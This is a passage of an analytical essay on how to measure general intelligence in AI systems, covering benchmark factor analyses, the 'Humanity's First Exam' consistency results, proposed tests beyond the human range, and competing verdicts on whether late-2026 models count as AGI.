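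Krakauer also concludes that, beneath the common factor, models gain one ability at the expense of another. After he removed that factor, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, and the average of all 10 was −0.24. The method itself produces most of this pattern. If a teacher records each student's marks in five subjects as differences from that student's own average, the differences must add up to zero, so a mark above the average in one subject has to be offset by marks below it in others. With five equally weighted subjects that vary equally, the average correlation is always −0.25. Krakauer's five benchmarks had almost equal weights, so −0.24 is close to what he would have found without any trade-off. The positive correlations that remained between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53) are more informative.

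The common factor gives benchmarks some validity for language models, since a model's result on one helps predict its result on another. It does not show that the models are general. Like g in people, it describes differences between test-takers, so a weakness they all shared would not affect it. All five benchmarks also consist of written problems that people devised, so a model could lead on all of them and still be unable to count the mugs in a photograph. Krakauer's data also stop in December 2025.

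### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google present a test of 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

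The exam's questions are based on the kinds of AI mistakes that people share on social media when a new model comes out. A question qualified only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries and at least three out of four people solved it without a calculator, web search or AI. The designers then wrote variants of each question with different names, wording or layout, and discarded ambiguous or faulty ones. The final exam has 136 groups of four closely related questions.

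Kelly and colleagues gave the exam to 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter measure credits a model for a group of four questions only if it answers each one correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure the five best averaged 86%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. Small gaps between models also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on the stricter measure.

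A model's score will inevitably drop somewhat when it needs 16 correct answers instead of one. Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers in a group right 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better than that because it got about 2% of the questions wrong every time and was almost always right on the rest, so asking it again would rarely have helped.

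Kelly and colleagues infer that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they can solve at least one of the four questions in every group. Astra's results better fit the view that it has a few lasting blind spots. If it can count the mugs in three pictures but miscounts those in the fourth on every attempt, it lacks something the fourth picture requires. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes failed.

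About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. Giving models more time to reason hardly helped with these. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle, missing the detail that Kelly and colleagues had changed, or accepted a false premise.

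People made different mistakes from the models. When a question concerned an event that never happened, three out of four people answered with the name of a real treaty. Across 19 categories of question, models tended to do better where people did worse (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models. A person who couldn't count four mugs would probably have trouble with many other things, but the same failure in a model predicts very little about how well it does at logical deduction.

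The exam provides less evidence about whether people are more reliable than machines. Individual people answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models, even though Kelly and colleagues had chosen questions that people found easy. They did not test people's consistency. If people's mistakes were independent, someone who was right 90.8% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only 21% of the time. Their mistakes probably cluster as the models' do, so the true figure could be much higher. The questions were also selected from models' weak points, so Astra's 2% is not its error rate on everyday requests.

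### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. If a machine proves theorems but miscounts mugs, they reject both the conclusion that the theorems show how intelligent it is and the conclusion that the miscounting shows it is a fraud. The terms describe how similar a mind is to a typical human one and do not rank it. By their account, a dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is stranger than either.

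On one definition, intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and it is more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. No mind succeeds everywhere, so one failure cannot show that a system lacks general intelligence. In some optical illusions, people see two equal lines as unequal even after measuring them. A creature immune to the illusion might find this absurd, but nobody concludes from it that people lack general intelligence.

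Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the same argument to defend image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier changes its answer. Critics have taken this as proof that such programs never learned what the objects are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers responded consistently to features that people cannot see. The mistakes therefore come from a different way of recognising objects, which also works well on most ordinary photographs.

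This conflicts with Morris and colleagues' proposed rule that testers can show a system is not AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. Under that rule, a few pictures of mugs might be enough to disqualify Astra. The conflict largely disappears once "human-level" and "general" have separate meanings. Failing at something almost everyone can do is good evidence that a system doesn't match people at everything, but weak evidence about how general it is, because it may be able to do many other things that people can't.

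However, a machine's defenders could use this argument to deflect any criticism by dismissing each failure as merely strange. A failure's importance depends on how many useful tasks it rules out and whether the system can work around it. Illusions rarely cause people trouble because people can check what they see, as a carpenter does by measuring a line. A machine that miscounts overlapping objects might do no harm in a law office, but it would be a poor choice for checking stock in a warehouse unless it could count another way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim only that odd errors prove little "on their own", so their argument allows that a large collection of errors could prove a great deal.

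### Testing beyond the human range

To find out whether a machine is more general than people, testers need problems that people cannot solve but whose answers they can check. Formal mathematics already provides some, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, even if no person could have found that proof. Kelly and colleagues cite a Lean proof from November 2026 of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. But solving one open problem shows great proficiency in one field and is little evidence of breadth.

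A broader test could use families of problems that start within human ability and become steadily harder in a single respect. The human limits on working memory, memory fidelity and transfer suggest three such scales:

| What increases | What stays the same | Example | How a program checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of interacting parts | Length of the instructions | Set the dials of an unfamiliar simulated machine so that it reaches a target | Runs the simulation |
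| Amount to remember | Number of clauses that decide each case | Apply an invented legal code of 50, 5,000 or 500,000 clauses | Applies the rules that generated the code |
| Distance from familiar problems | Number of rooms | Find a route through a maze in 2, 3, 4 or 12 dimensions | Follows the route room by room |

In the dial test, the test-taker would experiment with the dials to work out what they do. On an easy machine, each effect might depend on two dials. Halford's participants did no better than chance when they had to relate five variables, so testers could start with fewer and work up to ten or more. The rules would need some structure, because no learner can predict arbitrary effects. A rule such as "the pump runs when more of the first five dials are up than of the last five" depends on all ten dials but is short enough to discover.

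If exactly three clauses decided each case, lengthening the legal code would instead give the test-taker more to remember or search, without requiring more complex reasoning. A machine that remembered every clause would have an advantage over people that grew with the length of the code.

The maze uses a weakness that Chollet describes in another passage quoted by Yampolskiy. People are good at finding their way in two dimensions, worse in three, and "effectively unable to handle 4D and higher". A maze can have 4,096 rooms in any of these forms:

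- 64 × 64 in two dimensions
- 16 × 16 × 16 in three
- 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 in four
- 2 multiplied by itself twelve times in twelve

Each room has a list of coordinates, and every door leads to a room that differs by one step in one coordinate. A simple search program would have to keep track of the same number of rooms in each maze, though a maze with more dimensions could have more doors to try. A person who can picture a floor plan could not picture a four-dimensional maze and would have to work from the coordinates. If a machine's performance also fell in four dimensions, that would suggest it had inherited a human way of thinking about space.

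Dimensions are easy to count, but there is no agreed general measure of how far a problem is from familiar ones. That distance also depends on the test-taker, since a model may have seen thousands of four-dimensional puzzles in training. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 judged how similar two games were partly by the length of a program that could solve both, and testers could adapt that method to compare new problems with known ones.

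The result would be the level at which a test-taker's success rate fell below, say, half. A person might manage four interacting dials and a machine twelve. Here too, the result would depend on which tools the test-taker could use. Krakauer compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write.

Specialised software could do very well on any one of these scales, but a search program written for mazes could not work with a legal code. A test of generality would therefore have to give the same system all the families of problems, along with ones its developers had not seen, and allow it limited practice on each.

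A more serious objection is that these tests still include only problems that are easy to score, because a program must be able to check the answers. They leave out bringing up a child, settling a dispute or deciding which scientific question is worth asking. Nobody needs to get through a twelve-dimensional maze, so success would matter only if it predicted something else, as with digit span, and researchers would have to establish that for machines. They could check whether systems that do well with many interacting dials also do better at useful problems of the same kind, such as predicting a protein's shape, where laboratory measurements provide the answer.

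### Why human baselines are still needed

Even with tests beyond the human range, comparisons with people are still necessary. Employers need them to choose between a person and a machine, and scores are hard to interpret without them. A score of 40% is impressive if experts get 10% but alarming if children get 95%. Humanity's First Exam found the blind spots it reports by looking for questions that people find easy, which tests of expert knowledge miss.

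Many of the existing baselines are weak, however. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and trick wording, has a human average of 83.7%, based on nine people. Its creators used to report on its website that this beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have now crossed out that claim. The lead over Claude Fable was only 1.8 points. If, for illustration, the nine people's scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, their average would have a standard error of 10 ÷ √9 = 3.3 points, so a different nine people could easily have reversed the result. Humanity's First Exam used four people per question and gave each of them one attempt. The large, representative sample in DeepMind's proposed protocol would be considerably better than both.

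Researchers can also use comparisons with people to check the tests themselves. Designers of a new scale of generality must choose which problems to include and how to weight them, and some choices will give silly results. For example, if a scale ranks a maze-solving program above people, who can learn trades, languages and sciences that the program can't, it probably measures proficiency at mazes rather than generality.

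## Whether current AI systems count as AGI

The strongest models available in late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, meet some definitions of AGI but not others. Most public claims that AGI has arrived concern earlier models, and few people who make them have said what standard they used. Four academics who made the claim in *Nature* in February 2026 did state their standard.

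### The case made in Nature

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks began with a common informal definition, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, under which a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They argued that it doesn't have to be perfect, master every subject, work the way a human brain does, or surpass people, according to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California.

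Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation, where GPT-4.5 had passed for human in 73% of Turing-test conversations, more often than the people did. The next is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They judged that leading models had reached the first two levels and that this was more than enough to count as AGI. The third level may since have come within reach, at least in mathematics. In September, AGI Society reports, OpenAI disclosed an internal model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

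They conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." They assume that humans do possess it, and set aside the opposing view as too far removed from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, identified this as the important step. If people are only weakly general, the comparison can still hold, but it shows only that language models are weakly general too.

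Another philosopher, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it a bias towards humans when critics say that some human tasks need a body. They could avoid this inconsistency by limiting their definition to tasks that don't require a body, as METR does.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. This is a good reason not to define intelligence by output alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that a particular machine is intelligent, because its developers could not have stored answers to games they had never seen.

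*Nature* also published a reply, which Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expanded in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues replaced this with success on benchmarks, which developers can train for. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. They are largely right about the history, since early AGI researchers did stress learning. But productivity depends on both what AI can do and how quickly firms adopt it, and the paper's examples come from older models. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people did, which shows some of the flexibility that Quattrociocchi and colleagues say is missing, although only in one kind of game.

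Chen and colleagues disagree with Chollet about whether learning speed matters to intelligence. They answer the objection that language models need far more data than children by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year. That is true, but the faster learner is more intelligent under Chollet's definition, so the reply works only for someone who has already decided that learning speed doesn't count.

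### Brockman and Huang

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

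Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had made the chips that trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. According to TechSpot (2026), he based the first, in March, on the popularity of AI agents, and more recently told investors that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. A system that is general only for certain tasks is not general in any sense that researchers use.

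Neither man named a test. The Next Web reports that Brockman relied on OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", which leaves unclear which humans and at which tasks. Huang's financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but his statement can't be checked without a standard. OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

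### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, AGI Society, which represents the research community that grew up around the term, compared Astra's results with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed over the decades. It found that none of the tests was generally accepted. There was evidence only from earlier GPT models on Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain. Astra had also not been directly tested on several other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. Some of the proposed tests, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, require a robot.

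The Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. A stronger internal model had produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check. Even if a company's models can together do everything, it may not have a single model that can.

One of the proposals in the comparison came from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who had made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They chose ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks differ greatly in how many people can do them:

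| Who can do them | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Most adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; learn the basics of a new video game within hours |
| Trained professionals | Write accurate short biographies; write legal briefs without invented cases; write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description; turn written proofs into a form a computer can check |
| Very few people | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a discovery worthy of a Nobel |

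The first two rows contain only seven tasks, so a system cannot complete eight without producing at least one piece of prizeworthy work. A typical person would complete about three. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof are relevant to two of the tasks, but the ARC-AGI-3 games were much simpler than commercial games, and work on one proof does not show that Astra can handle any proof.

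### The verdict under each definition

The table gives a judgement for each of the main definitions. The last column shows whether an ordinary adult would meet the same standard.

| Standard | Most relevant evidence | Strongest models of late 2026 | Typical person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Expert results in many subjects | Probably meet it | Meets it |
| "Competent" in Morris and colleagues | High scores on professional tests, but no agreed list of tasks | Probably meet it for short tasks; doubtful for long ones | Fails |
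| 100% in Hendrycks and colleagues | 57% for GPT-5; no score for newer models | Probably fail | Fails |
| Above the median in all ten of DeepMind's faculties | No published profile | Unknown | Fails |
| OpenAI's charter | Mixed results on office work | Not shown to meet it | Fails |
| ARC Prize's definition | Human efficiency on short games | Meet it for those games; untested on skills that take months | Fails for some skills |
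| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Partial evidence on a few | Not shown to meet it | Fails |
| Universal intelligence | No exact score is possible | No pass mark | No pass mark |

Whether a system counts as AGI depends heavily on which of Morris and colleagues' levels is used as the threshold. In 2023, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared that year's language models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run many kinds of program. This fits the Emerging level, and the models of late 2026 are far beyond it. Whether they have reached the Competent level depends on which tasks count and how long each one takes.

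Under the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, the main uncertainty is how to score memory. A model with full marks for everything except long-term storage would score 90%. OpenAI has given Astra a feature that lets it keep notes during long jobs and search its earlier work. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system remembers through its internal connections or a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it learns and adapts. A grader who agreed might give Astra most of the ten points for long-term storage, while one who wanted it to improve with practice, as a trainee does, might give it few. Errors in visual perception would probably keep Astra below 100% either way.

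GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both beat the original Astra on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, but that doesn't settle whether they could learn a trade as efficiently as a person.

### Mathematics and office work

The charter's standard, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, is the hardest to judge. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that hardly anyone could solve, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows that many people carry out in their jobs.

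One likely reason is that computers can check mathematical answers automatically, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. Another is that small errors add up over a long job. A worker who gets each step right 97.6% of the time will complete 36 steps without a mistake only 42% of the time (0.976³⁶), which is close to Astra's score on AutomationBench. The match is a coincidence, since a Tier 4 problem is not a step in a workflow, but the calculation shows that a very able system can still be a poor choice for long unsupervised jobs.

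By the same arithmetic, a person who got 98% of the steps right would finish 48% of such jobs without a mistake, though people often notice and correct their errors. OpenAI gave no human score for AutomationBench, so the 41.4% doesn't show whether Astra is behind an office worker, or by how much.

OpenAI's own test, GDPval, would provide better evidence, because it has professionals compare a model's work with that of people in the same occupation. The news site EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for Astra, which leaves a gap in the evidence on the point that the charter makes decisive.

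Any verdict on whether current AI systems count as AGI may soon be out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% on AutomationBench, and Anthropic's models went from 17.4% with Claude Fable 5 to 31.4% with Claude Fable 5.1. Sol's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after these results and are probably better at the tasks the benchmark tests.

### Whether critics ask more of machines than of people

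Chen and colleagues complain that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. The table largely supports them, since a typical person fails nearly every standard that has a pass mark. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, similarly objects that several of Marcus's ten tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. The objection is fair for the three prizeworthy tasks. But the standard by which Forrester calls Astra AGI is too low. It only requires a system to work well in a specific domain under close supervision, which leaves out most of what "general" means.

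If the question is whether a machine is as general as a person, it is unfair to require the machine to do more than people can. But it is often reasonable to ask for more evidence that it can do the same things, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Maudlin defends this extra scrutiny on similar grounds, arguing that how a system came about is relevant evidence and that using it is not bias.

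Some critics judge AI systems by easy tasks. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The results of Humanity's First Exam, which asks easy questions, suggest that he is right, even for GPT-6.2 Astra. But people also got some of the questions wrong, so a few such mistakes don't distinguish machines from people.

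### What the disagreement shows

Huxiu argues that if a machine had reached AGI, the dispute over whether it had would have ended, yet even three OpenAI executives have given different answers about how close the company is. This would be a good argument if everyone used the same definition. But people who use different definitions can agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The dispute would end only when a machine met all the definitions in common use, including those that no person meets.

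Others attribute the disagreement to the concept of AGI itself. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to Chen and colleagues, describes human-level intelligence as a set of intertwined abilities, so AI can have it in one sense and lack it in another. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that no definition is stable enough to judge Astra by. The mixed verdicts in the table support both views, at least for anyone who wants a single yes or no.

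A vague concept can still be useful. "Adult" has no sharp boundary in biology, but we can easily classify a toddler or a grandmother. Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, but point out that a pocket calculator clearly doesn't have it.

The vagueness of "AGI" matters more as AI systems come closer to qualifying. When AlphaGo was the most famous AI system, it failed every serious definition of AGI, so leaving the term vague caused no problems. As of late 2026, whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition. A law or contract that takes effect when a company builds AGI might already apply under Chen and colleagues' definition but be years from applying under the charter's. Legislators dealt with the vagueness of "adult" by setting an age, and anyone drafting a rule about AGI has to choose something just as definite, such as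 a named test, a pass mark and who will grade it.
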